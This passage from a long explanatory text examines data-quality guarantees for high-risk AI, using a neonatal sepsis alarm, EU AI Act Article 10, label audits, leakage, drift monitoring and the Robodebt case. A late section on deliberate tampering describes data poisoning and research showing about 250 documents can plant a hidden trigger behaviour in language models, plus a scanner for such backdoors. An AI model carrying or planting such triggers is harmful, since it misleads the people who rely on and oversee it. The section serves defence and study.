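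False alarms also remained common. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, there were 21 to 35 alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues show that such figures depend heavily on the method of counting. When they used each patient's highest score, they found an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alarms for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would receive them, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every true one. Using the highest score makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis usually leave within hours and have less time to set off a false alarm.

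Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct alerts. The hospitals in their study used the model without training it locally, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a hospital should test its silencing rule together with the model.

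None of the studies of the second version showed that patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model. It found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on the original version was introduced, but it compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Dutta's team stored the second version's scores without showing them to clinicians. This is a safe way to test a model on a hospital's own patients before using it, but it cannot show whether a nurse will delay acting because no alarm has sounded.

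## What a guarantee of data quality has to state

The billing codes behind Epic's first sepsis model were presumably good enough for sending bills, but they were poor evidence of whether and when a patient had sepsis. Data quality therefore means *fitness for purpose*, or how well the data suit their intended use. AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority, similarly describes data quality requirements as expressing the specific needs of a use, which can include legal duties, contracts and internal policies.

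A supplier who calls a data set "95% accurate" promises very little without specifying the purpose, population, period, property and tolerated error. For the sepsis alarm, a usable guarantee with illustrative limits might state that the data are for training an hourly alarm and cover infants born at 32 weeks or earlier, in the hospital that supplied the records, from 2008 until 2019. It would also state that specialists who reviewed each infant's full record would reject the infection label in at most 5% of cases, and that an audit supports this limit with 95% confidence.

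A guarantee of data quality has to state the population, period, property and purpose it covers, because leaving any of them out can lead to mistakes. Without the population, another hospital might use the data for infants born at term. Without the period, users might not ask whether monitors from 2008 resemble today's. Without the property, "95% accurate" could refer to the spelling of names. The purpose matters even when every value is correct. One heart rate value a minute may be enough for an hourly score, but it is too few for studying how the rate varies from one beat to the next.

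### From Article 10 to claims that someone can check

Article 10(3) of the AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible" for the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the wording as amended in 2026. None of these requirements is numerical, so a provider has to restate each one as a claim that could be shown to be false. The limits in this table are illustrative.

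| Criterion | Claim for the sepsis alarm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every input exists on the ward before a doctor suspects sepsis | Compare the time at which each value was available with the time of the prediction |
| Representativeness | The share of infants in each band of gestational age is within 5 percentage points of the ward's | Compare the data with the last two years of admissions |
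| Freedom from error | At most 5% of the infection labels are wrong | Have specialists review a random sample |
| Completeness | No hour used for training has a gap of more than 10 minutes | Count the gaps by length, infant and cause |

The law's qualifiers matter. The Commission's summary, printed above the legal text, says data sets must be "free of errors" but omits the law's phrase "to the best extent possible". The summary is not binding, and no sepsis data set could meet that standard, because blood cultures can be contaminated.

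Article 10 also requires the provider to consider where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what they are supposed to measure. The provider must look for gaps and for biases that could harm people, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The data must suit the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work. aai-institute's *Data quality* matches the four criteria with engineering checks, such as detecting missing values, but warns that technical checks need organisational measures to be fully effective.

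Representative data do not have to be a miniature copy of the ward. With 292 infected infants and 1,497 controls, 16% of the infants in Van den Berg's comparison had an infection. This helped the model to learn what distinguishes them. But in any given hour, far fewer than 16% of the infants on a ward are likely to have sepsis, so a model fitted to these proportions would give probabilities that are too high. If the true share were 1% (illustrative), the correction would be:

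corrected odds = model's odds × (0.01 / 0.99) / (292 / 1,497)

A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which the correction reduces to about 0.052, a probability of about 5%. A nurse who took the score for a 50% chance of sepsis would be badly wrong, but the alarm could still work because the ward can set its threshold by counting alarms. The correction assumes that infected and uninfected infants on the ward otherwise resemble their counterparts in the data.

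Article 10 allows a provider to meet the criteria by combining several data sets. A team with too few records of very premature infants could therefore add records from a second hospital. That would improve the proportions, but if most of the infected infants came from one hospital, the model might learn to recognise that hospital's monitors instead of the infection.

### What the standards add

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the European edition of the second part of ISO/IEC 5259, an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning. It covers 23 characteristics and ways to measure them. Several go beyond the four criteria in Article 10, including traceability, timeliness and how up to date the data are. The standard treats balance and representativeness as separate characteristics, and a team may have to choose between them, since a data set with equal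 numbers of infected and healthy infants is balanced but does not represent any ward.

The third part sets requirements for managing data quality. The scope given in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) excludes detailed methods and metrics. The fourth part describes a common process, which CEN-CENELEC's draft for European adoption extends to the labelling of training data. An organisation can use the series to decide what to measure and who is responsible. It would still have to work out for itself that a sepsis alarm can tolerate 5% wrong labels but not 10%.

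Europe is also writing a data set standard, prEN 18284, with the AI Act in mind. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, it will define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which closely follow Article 10(3). Davenport (2025), who leads the responsible working group, outlined a June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The draft treated raw data separately from *annotations*, the labels that people add, and covered a data set's life from planning to retirement. It also addressed the "semantic independence" of test data. This would presumably rule out training a model on one hour of an infant's readings and testing it on an adjacent hour, even though the records differ.

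In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) still listed this standard and a companion on bias as under development. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even after publication they will create the legal presumption of conformity only once the Commission has reviewed them against the Act and listed them in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 5259 had not been listed there by October 2026, so following it is useful evidence of careful work but does not create the presumption.

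Pressure to finish may also affect the standard's content. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that allows AI standards to skip the final vote after a positive public enquiry. The committee then leaves any enquiry comments for the next version. If the data set standard takes this route, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together, so makers of medical devices and other regulated products may have to wait for a further version.

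### Sensitive data and the search for bias

Sometimes a provider cannot check for bias without data that European law restricts. For example, pulse oximeters measure oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings of 92% to 96% with blood tests from the same patients. The true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and in 3.6% of those from white patients. These patients were adults, but the sepsis model for infants also relies on oxygen saturation. To find out whether it misses more infections in infants with dark skin, its developers would need a record of skin colour or ethnic origin.

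Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum (2024) examined that provision in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, in light of a conflict between non-discrimination and data protection law. The 2026 amendment replaced Article 10(5) with a wider permission in a new Article 4a. This also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as *deployers*, the organisations that use AI systems.

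ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction* allows an organisation to use such data for this purpose only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. The organisation must restrict reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

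The EDPB and EDPS, the EU's two data protection bodies, supported the amendment's general aim. But in January 2026, Mondaq reports, they recommended that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary and that the law clearly limit its scope. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test for everyone. The wider permission does not require anyone to look for bias, although providers of high-risk systems will have to do so under Article 10(2).

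Nobody has settled what "strictly necessary" means in practice. Davenport said in 2025 that the working group was not standardising the old provision, partly because it was a conditional permission and partly because the committee lacked the knowledge to define such terms. The duty to delete is also a problem, because a hospital that corrected its alarm and then erased the ethnic data would have to collect them again to check two years later whether the correction still worked.

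### Auditing a sample of labels

The simplest way to estimate how many labels are wrong is to draw a random sample and have competent people check it. Suppose they find 30 errors in 1,000 labels. The estimated error rate is 3%, and the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is:

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) = 0.03 ± 0.011

The audit found that 3% of the sample was wrong, which gives a range from 1.9% to 4.1% for the full data set. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable when errors are rare, runs from 2.1% to 4.3%. In a data set of 100,000 labels, that means between about 2,100 and 4,300 wrong ones. The audit would therefore support a guarantee of at most 5% errors, but not one of at most 4%.

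The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct labels, about 10 of the 30 apparent errors are actually correct labels. They can also miss the same errors as the original staff. A specialist who sees only a positive culture cannot tell that the specimen was contaminated, so the audit would confirm a wrong label.

An overall error rate is also a poor guide to the error rate in small groups. Suppose that 2% of the records come from infants born before 25 weeks. If the reviewers did not note which records these were, an overall error rate of 3% would be compatible with every label in the group being wrong. If they did note this, they could estimate the group's error rate separately, but from only about 20 labels in the sample. Even if all 20 were correct, the 95% upper bound on the group's error rate would be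 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

To estimate the error rate within a group, the team should calculate a sample size for that group. If it expects an error rate p and wants a margin of d on either side, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For an expected rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or 457 labels. A simple random sample would need nearly 23,000 labels to include that many from a group that makes up 2% of the data. Sampling the 457 directly from the group takes far less labeling, but the team then has to weight each group by its true share when it calculates the overall rate. If the small group had 20% errors and the rest of the data had 2%, the overall rate would be 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.4%. Averaging the two groups without weights would give 11%.

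There may not be 457 labels to check, since the preterm study had only 292 infected infants. For a group of known size N, the team can reduce the sample from n to n / (1 + (n − 1) / N), which here is 457 / (1 + 456 / 292), or 179. That is already most of the 292, so the team might as well review them all. The reduced number applies only to the labels in this data set. To estimate how often cultures will mislead doctors about future infants, the team would need the full 457.

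### Missing values, proxies and leaks

Completeness is often given as a percentage, which hides where the gaps are. A monitor that should record one value a minute and loses 2% of them is missing about 29 minutes a day. Losing scattered minutes would hardly affect an hourly score, but losing all 29 in a row while staff were resuscitating the infant would remove the most informative half hour. If the team then deleted all incomplete records, it would exclude some of the sickest infants from the data, and if it filled the gaps with the last good value, those infants would look stable.

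In hospital records, a missing value can carry information. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied 272 kinds of laboratory test at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether a doctor had ordered the test, regardless of the result, was associated with the patient's survival three years later. For many tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. A model trained on such records therefore learns about doctors' thinking as well as patients' health.

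*Proxies* cause a different problem. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the team wants to know, as the time of a positive culture stands in for the start of an infection. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial program that chose patients in the United States for extra care by predicting their medical costs as a proxy for their needs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit of the cost records would not have revealed this problem, because the records could have been entirely accurate. This is why Article 10 makes providers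 state what their data are supposed to measure.

*Leakage* occurs when the inputs contain information about the answer that the model will not have in real use. For sepsis, the obvious leaks are antibiotics and laboratory orders, which show that a doctor already suspects it. The number of temperature readings could be another, since a worried nurse may take the infant's temperature more often. Heart rate and oxygen saturation are safer inputs because the monitor records them every minute whether or not anyone is worried. To check for leaks, the team can ask when each value becomes available and why it was recorded.

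The choice of reference time can also reveal which infants are infected. Infected infants have a natural reference time, when staff took the positive culture, but healthy infants do not. If Van den Berg's team had picked a random day for the healthy infants, the model might have learned to distinguish a ten-day-old from a forty-day-old instead of detecting infection. The team therefore generated an equivalent time for each healthy infant.

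Such mistakes are common in research. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews from 17 fields that found leakage in a total of 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies reporting that complex models predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leaks. As with Epic's original model, a leak may remain hidden because it makes the results look good.

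### Finding wrong labels with a model

Checking labels at random is inefficient when only 3% are wrong. Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) uses a model's predictions to find the labels most likely to be wrong.

To apply this to the sepsis data, the team would divide the infants into five parts, train a model on four of them and use it to score the fifth. It would repeat this until every infant had a score from a model that had not seen that infant's label. For each label, the team would then average the probability that the model gave to that label across the infants who carry it. These averages would serve as thresholds. If the averages were 0.60 for "infected" and 0.90 for "uninfected", an infant labelled "uninfected" would be a suspect if the probability of infection was 0.60 or more, and an infant labelled "infected" would be a suspect if the probability of being uninfected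 was 0.90 or more.

Separate thresholds for each class are useful because models tend to be less confident about some classes than others. With a single threshold of 0.90, the program might never flag a missed infection. Counting the flagged examples for each pair of labels also gives an estimate of which mistakes are most common. People then review the flagged examples, starting with the most likely errors.

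Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class and not on the individual case. That is doubtful for sepsis, since subtle infections are probably harder to label than obvious ones. With an AUC of only 0.73, the preterm model would also flag many infants who are unusual but correctly labelled. If staff had made the same mistake throughout a small group, the model could learn the mistake and fail to flag it. Confident learning is therefore a good way to choose which labels to check first, but estimating how many are wrong still requires a random sample.

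In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a program to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets. Human reviewers confirmed about half of them. The error rate averaged 3.3% across the test sets and was about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These figures are minimums because the reviewers checked only the flagged labels. Errors on this scale can change which model seems better. On the ImageNet test with corrected labels, a small image model would outperform a larger one if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points.

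Later audits found similar or worse problems in tests for language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, contained an error. Of the virology questions checked, 57% did, so the overall rate would have badly misled anyone using the test to judge a model's knowledge of viruses.

SWE-bench Verified shows that a dataset can still contain errors after a careful check. It consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automated tests that determine whether an AI system has solved each one. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software developers had screened 1,699 problems to remove unsuitable ones. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a new audit of 138 problems that its models had often failed. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.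 Some tests accepted only programs written in a particular way, and others checked for features that the problem did not mention.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models had failed them, so the 59.4% fault rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 have this fault. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores, and it stopped recommending the benchmark. The same tests may have been good enough for comparing weak models in 2024.

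### Accurate records, wrong debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused serious harm using largely accurate records. From 2015 the government used tax data to look for welfare overpayments. These data showed each person's annual income, but entitlement to the main working-age benefits depended on income in each fortnight. When people did not supply payslips or other details, sometimes for work several years earlier, the system divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

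In a hypothetical case, someone earns A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other sixteen in the year. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. With no income in those sixteen fortnights, the person is entitled to the full A$600 and owes nothing. But the annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400. The system therefore calculates a debt of 16 × 400 = A$6,400.

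An auditor could have compared the tax records with employers' records and found hardly any errors. The annual totals were fit for calculating annual tax, but they could not be used to work out what someone had earned in a particular fortnight unless that person's income had been steady all year, which is least likely for people who move in and out of work. The records therefore did not meet the guarantee's terms on purpose and period, and a lower error rate would not have fixed this.

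The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of this. In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. The government had expected the scheme to save about A$4.8 billion, but the Commission put its net cost at about A$565 million.

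The Commission also found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. The department had used averaging before, but Robodebt applied it on a much larger scale, reduced staff involvement, and left people to disprove the debts. The Commission's 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions that would give people a clear way to have decisions reviewed and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

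### What documentation can guarantee

A *datasheet* is a standard document that accompanies a data set. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) proposed questions about why someone created the data, what they contain, how people collected and cleaned them, which uses are suitable, and who maintains them. A datasheet for the sepsis data would state that the infection labels come from blood cultures, that the onset times are estimates, and that the data exclude infants born after 32 weeks. A named contact would also help developers report faults to the people who collected the data, which Rismani and colleagues found they often have no way to do.

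A datasheet can make a guarantee of data quality specific enough to check. If it gives a label audit's sampling method and the number of errors found, another team can repeat the audit and may find that the claim is false. But a datasheet does not correct wrong labels, and its writers can report only what they know. It also describes the data at one date, so it cannot reveal later drift or tampering.

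Many datasheets omit what a user most needs. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 documents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. Among the 100 most downloaded data sets, 86% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 8% of those with no downloads. The section on what to consider before using the data, including social effects and limitations, took up only about 2% of the text. The facts that do appear may also be wrong. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) checked the licences of more than 1,800 text data sets. Popular hosting sites left out the licence in over 70% of cases and often made errors in the licences they did list.

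A document also cannot prevent misuse by people who already know about the problem. A datasheet for the Australian tax records would have stated that they were annual totals, but officials knew this, and the 2014 legal warning was in writing too. To stop Robodebt, someone with the authority to refuse that use of the data would have had to act on this information.

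## Checking data while the system is in use

The sepsis alarm needs hourly checks on data that no specialist has reviewed, because an audit of old records cannot show whether new readings are sound. Rismani and colleagues reported that the Dutch hospital was running the model in *shadow mode*, in which it calculates scores but clinicians do not use them. This is a good time to build the checks, because a fault found then does not delay any infant's treatment.

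### One reading's path to an alert

Suppose a monitor records an oxygen saturation of 91% for an infant at 02:14. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a value reaches a model. The hospital stores the value in a database. A timer or an event, such as a new laboratory result, then triggers a request for a prediction. Software extracts the patient's data, turns them into features, runs the model and returns the result to the hospital's system, which displays any alert.

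The software first has to attach the reading to the right infant. Albu and colleagues suggest checking that linked records from two systems have the same date of birth. Twins usually share one, so a neonatal ward would also have to compare a unique identifier, such as the infant's wristband number.

The next rules check format and range. The value must be a number, in the expected unit and within possible limits, so a saturation of 140% fails. The limits have to suit the patients, since a length of one metre is possible for a child but not for a newborn. Format rules can discard useful information. Laboratories may report a result above a test's range as ">7650", and software that accepts only plain numbers would treat the highest results as missing.

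A range rule cannot catch a wrong value that looks possible. Albu and colleagues give the example of a slipped bladder catheter that records 32 °C, and suggest using only the highest temperature in a period such as 24 hours. This works for detecting fever but would hide the low temperatures that also matter on the sepsis ward. Comparing two sensors is safer, and Schmitt and colleagues recommend it for self-driving vehicles. The ward's software could compare the pulse rate from the oxygen clip with the heart rate from the chest electrodes, because a difference between them may mean the clip has slipped.

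Each value also needs a record of when it was measured and when it reached the system. In one of Albu's examples, a nurse finishes a task at 9:12 and enters it at 11:31, but the software records it as 8:00. A model trained on the recorded times would be built as if that information were available at 8:00, when the live system doesn't receive it until 11:31. Monitors avoid this problem, but their data can still arrive late. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a live model that predicted deaths after surgery from clinical data extracted every six hours. On that schedule, an hourly sepsis alarm would have new readings for only one score in six.

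Finally, the system should log where each value came from, both of its timestamps, any conversion or filled gap, and the versions of the software and model. According to Albu and colleagues, most hospital record systems do not keep a full history of changes, so the log should store the values exactly as the model received them. Engineers who discover a faulty monitor can then find every score it affected. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* also recommends reassessing a model's performance whenever someone changes how an input is mapped.

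### Whether live data match the training data

An infant should get the same score whether the software reads the live feed or the archive. To test this, Albu and colleagues recommend processing a complete past stay at once, then again piece by piece, as the data would have arrived. If the scores differ, the first run may have used data that would not yet have been available. Correcting errors in the training data by hand causes a similar mismatch, because the model learns from clean records but has to work with uncorrected ones.

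In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared live and archived data for a model that predicts infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* at the University of Michigan's hospital. They scored patients from the live feed for about a year and later extracted the same patients' data from the archive. Of the model's 8,070 features, 77% differed at least once, but only 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. The model also failed to run on 10 of 356 days.

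The AUC was 0.767 with live data and 0.783 with archived data for the same patients. It was 0.778 with archived data from the previous year, so the small drop in live use came from the data feed, not from changes in patients or care. The drop was not statistically significant. The predicted probabilities also became less accurate, mostly because of changes over time. Some large errors did not show up in these averages. In 46 hospital stays, the highest live and archived scores differed by at least 0.5, and in 41 of these, the model had failed to run on many days.

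### What to do when a check fails

The system can reject a value, use a fallback or alert a person. The right choice depends on how much information is missing and who can fix the fault. This table gives example rules for the sepsis alarm.

| What the check finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A saturation of 140% | Reject the value and treat it as missing |
| A gap of three minutes | Use the last valid reading and mark it as filled |
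| A gap of more than ten minutes | Give no score, show the time of the last valid reading and alert the nurse |
| No readings from any infant | Alert the ward and the technical staff, and rely on ordinary observation |
| A new data format after a monitor update | Withhold scores until a person has decided whether the data or the rule is wrong |

*Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a Google tool that applies a rule similar to the last one. The tool uses earlier data to build a *schema*, a summary of what the data should look like. When new data violate the schema, a person decides whether to fix the data or update the schema. If the software updated the schema itself, it could start to treat a fault as normal.

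People stop responding to data alerts, as they do to clinical alarms, if too many are false. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, describe a system at Meta that notified an engineer whenever the share of non-missing values for a feature fell by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Its replacement groups related features and compares each day with several earlier ones, so a Monday is not compared only with a Sunday. In a test on Instagram data, its alerts were correct 2.1 times as often, on average, as those of an earlier method. A ward could reduce the burden further by alerting nurses only to faults they can fix, such as a loose clip.

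### Three kinds of drift

The data as a whole can change even when every value passes these checks. *DriftGuard* (2026) names three kinds of change. *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, for example when a ward admits more very premature infants. *Label shift* is a change in how often the outcome occurs, for example when better hygiene halves the number of infections. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. For example, a new strain of bacteria might affect the heart rate less, so readings that used to be reassuring would now carry a higher risk.

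The remedy depends on the kind of drift. If infections become rarer but infected infants look the same as before, the team can adjust the model's probabilities for the new frequency. With concept drift, the team would probably have to retrain the model on recent cases. Correcting for the wrong kind of drift can do damage. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research in which people confused covariate shift with a change in the frequency of disease, and their correction made the model's probabilities less accurate.

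### The population stability index

Banks often measure changes in inputs with the *population stability index* (PSI). They sort the original data and the current data into the same bins, such as income bands, and compare the shares. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the formula:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

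Here qⱼ is the original share of the data in bin j, and Pⱼ is the current share. Suppose that half of the infants in the training data were born before 28 weeks and half later, and that the ward's mix is now 70% and 30% (illustrative numbers). Then:

PSI = (0.70 − 0.50) × ln(0.70 / 0.50) + (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30 / 0.50) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

By the usual rule, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. These thresholds are conventions that ignore the number of records and bins. *Enhancing Reliability in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the average PSI of two samples from an unchanged population as (B − 1) × (1/N + 1/M), where B is the number of bins and N and M are the sample sizes. With ten bins and 100 records in each sample, the average is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, which counts as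 a small change under the rule. With two bins and 25 infants in each sample, chance alone would produce a PSI of 0.17 or more about one time in seven. An empty bin makes the PSI infinite.

Tests of statistical significance take sample size into account, but with large samples they can flag changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues show that with 100,000 customers, a change in the share of men from 50% to 50.5% is highly significant, though few banks would care. They also suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the infants it is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80, so 80% of the distribution is unchanged. Whichever measure a hospital uses, it still has to decide how large a change would matter.

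### Why drift is a poor measure of harm

A large change in an input may do no harm. In a logistic regression, for example, it hardly affects the score if the input's weight is close to zero. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that methods designed to detect any shift therefore raise false alarms about harmless ones.

It can also be hard to guess which changes matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients in Toronto to study a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Their detector found no shift after two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test. It did find shifts at a third hospital after the numbers of two other blood tests done there changed. These shifts lowered the model's AUC by 0.12 for patients with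 respiratory diseases.

Harmful changes can also leave the inputs looking almost the same. Suppose that infants with sepsis account for 1% of the hourly readings, and that a new strain makes all these infants look healthy to the model. At most 1% of the readings would move to another bin. If the shares in two bins went from 50/50 to 51/49, the PSI would be only 0.0004, even though the model could no longer detect sepsis. In du Pisanie's example from banking, customers' records stay the same while rising prices make it harder for them to repay their debts.

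Drift measures are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they cannot replace checking the model's accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that these measures correlate only weakly with actual performance losses, and that people rely on them because outcomes arrive late or remain incomplete.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A bank that defines default over 12 months has to wait a year to find out whether its predictions were right. A blood culture takes up to two days, but a neonatal ward has to wait much longer for enough cases to judge its system. If the share of infections caught early fell from 47% to 35%, a ward with 25 infections a year would catch about nine early instead of twelve, a difference that chance alone could easily explain.

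Treatment can also change the outcomes that staff record. If an alarm leads a physician to give antibiotics before taking a culture, the culture may come back negative, and a correct alarm then counts as false. The opposite error can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose that 20 infants have sepsis in one year, the alarm catches 12, and cultures confirm the other eight. The recorded detection rate is 60%, which is correct. The next year the alarm catches only 10 of 20. Clinicians have come to trust its silence, so they take cultures from only six of the infants it missed and treat the other four for something else. The records now show 10 of 16 infections caught, or 63%. The alarm has got worse, but its recorded performance has improved. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

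To find the missing infections, specialists could review a random sample of infants for whom no alarm sounded, including those who never had a culture. In the meantime, *TRIAGE* recommends watching for changes in the distribution of predicted risks, periodically testing the model on new patients, and monitoring subgroups separately. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a test that raises an alarm only when performance has fallen too far and that limits the probability of a false alarm. Such a test can reduce needless investigations, but it would not correct outcomes that treatment has altered.

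### Faults that surface far downstream

Data faults are often noticed only long after they arise, and by people other than those who caused them. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan et al., 2021) documented this through interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The paper uses the term *data cascades* for data problems that build up and cause harm later in a project. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45% two or more in a single project. Because the group was small and worked mostly before the current generation of language models, these percentages are not estimates for the industry today.

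Later work by Shankar and colleagues describes a similar problem. In their example, an app update breaks the sound, which makes the data on users' listening wrong. A model retrained on these data adapts to the fault, so its performance drops again when engineers repair the sound. Testing the retrained model before release may not reveal the problem, because the test data come from the same faulty period.

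Hospitals have also found data faults only once a model was running. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* reports that when a Danish team connected a leukaemia model to a hospital's records, it found more missing values in key variables than expected. In a British study of demand for intensive care beds, *Development of a machine learning model*, some inputs were less complete in live data than in archived data, apparently because staff filled them in later. The model that used these inputs lost more accuracy in live use than a simpler model did. These cases show that the problem has persisted, but not whether it has become more or less common since 2021.

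### Deliberate tampering

In *data poisoning*, someone changes or adds training data to make a model misbehave. Accidental errors are usually spread across many kinds of cases, but an attacker can target one situation with a few bad examples. The model may then perform normally in every test that does not include that situation.

A random audit can easily miss such an attack. Suppose someone has altered ten of the 1,789 infants' records in the sepsis study, and specialists check 200 records at random. There is about a 30% chance that they see none of the ten. If they do see one, they will probably count it as an ordinary mistake, because the audit measures how common errors are, not whether they are deliberate. The data will still meet a guarantee of at most 5% errors.

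The problem is worse for language models, which learn from huge amounts of internet text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. The number needed stayed roughly the same even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If 250 such documents were among 100 million (an illustrative total), an audit of 10,000 would have only a 2.5% chance of including one. The main experiments made models produce meaningless text after a trigger phrase, so they do not show that more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant.

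The same study found that further training could weaken the planted behaviour. Researchers at Microsoft have since developed a scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), that checks a finished model for signs of hidden triggers. The scanner needs access to the model's internal parameters, so a hospital that can only send queries to a supplier's model could not use it.

A hospital can limit who may change its own training records and log every change. It can also store a digital fingerprint of the approved data set, a short code that changes if anyone alters a record. A fingerprint does not reveal tampering that happened before approval, so the hospital also needs to know where each record came from. If it regularly retrains the alarm on new records, it has to repeat these checks each time, because every update gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the data.

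## Deciding which cases go to a person

Data checks can stop a system from scoring a faulty reading, but the model will still get some cases wrong when the data is sound. One safeguard is *deferral*, in which the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. The sepsis alarm does something similar when it sounds, because the infant's case then goes to a clinician. If the alarm stays silent, the system has in effect decided that nothing needs doing, and nobody checks that decision unless staff notice symptoms themselves.

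### When a referral is worth its cost

Chow's rule, published in 1970, compares the cost of a likely error with the cost of a referral. Let an error cost 1 and a referral cost d, which covers the person's time and any mistakes the person makes. If p is the highest probability that the model gives to any answer, that answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. The expected cost of deciding is then

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

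A referral costs d whatever the true answer is, so it is cheaper when

1 − p > d, or p < 1 − d

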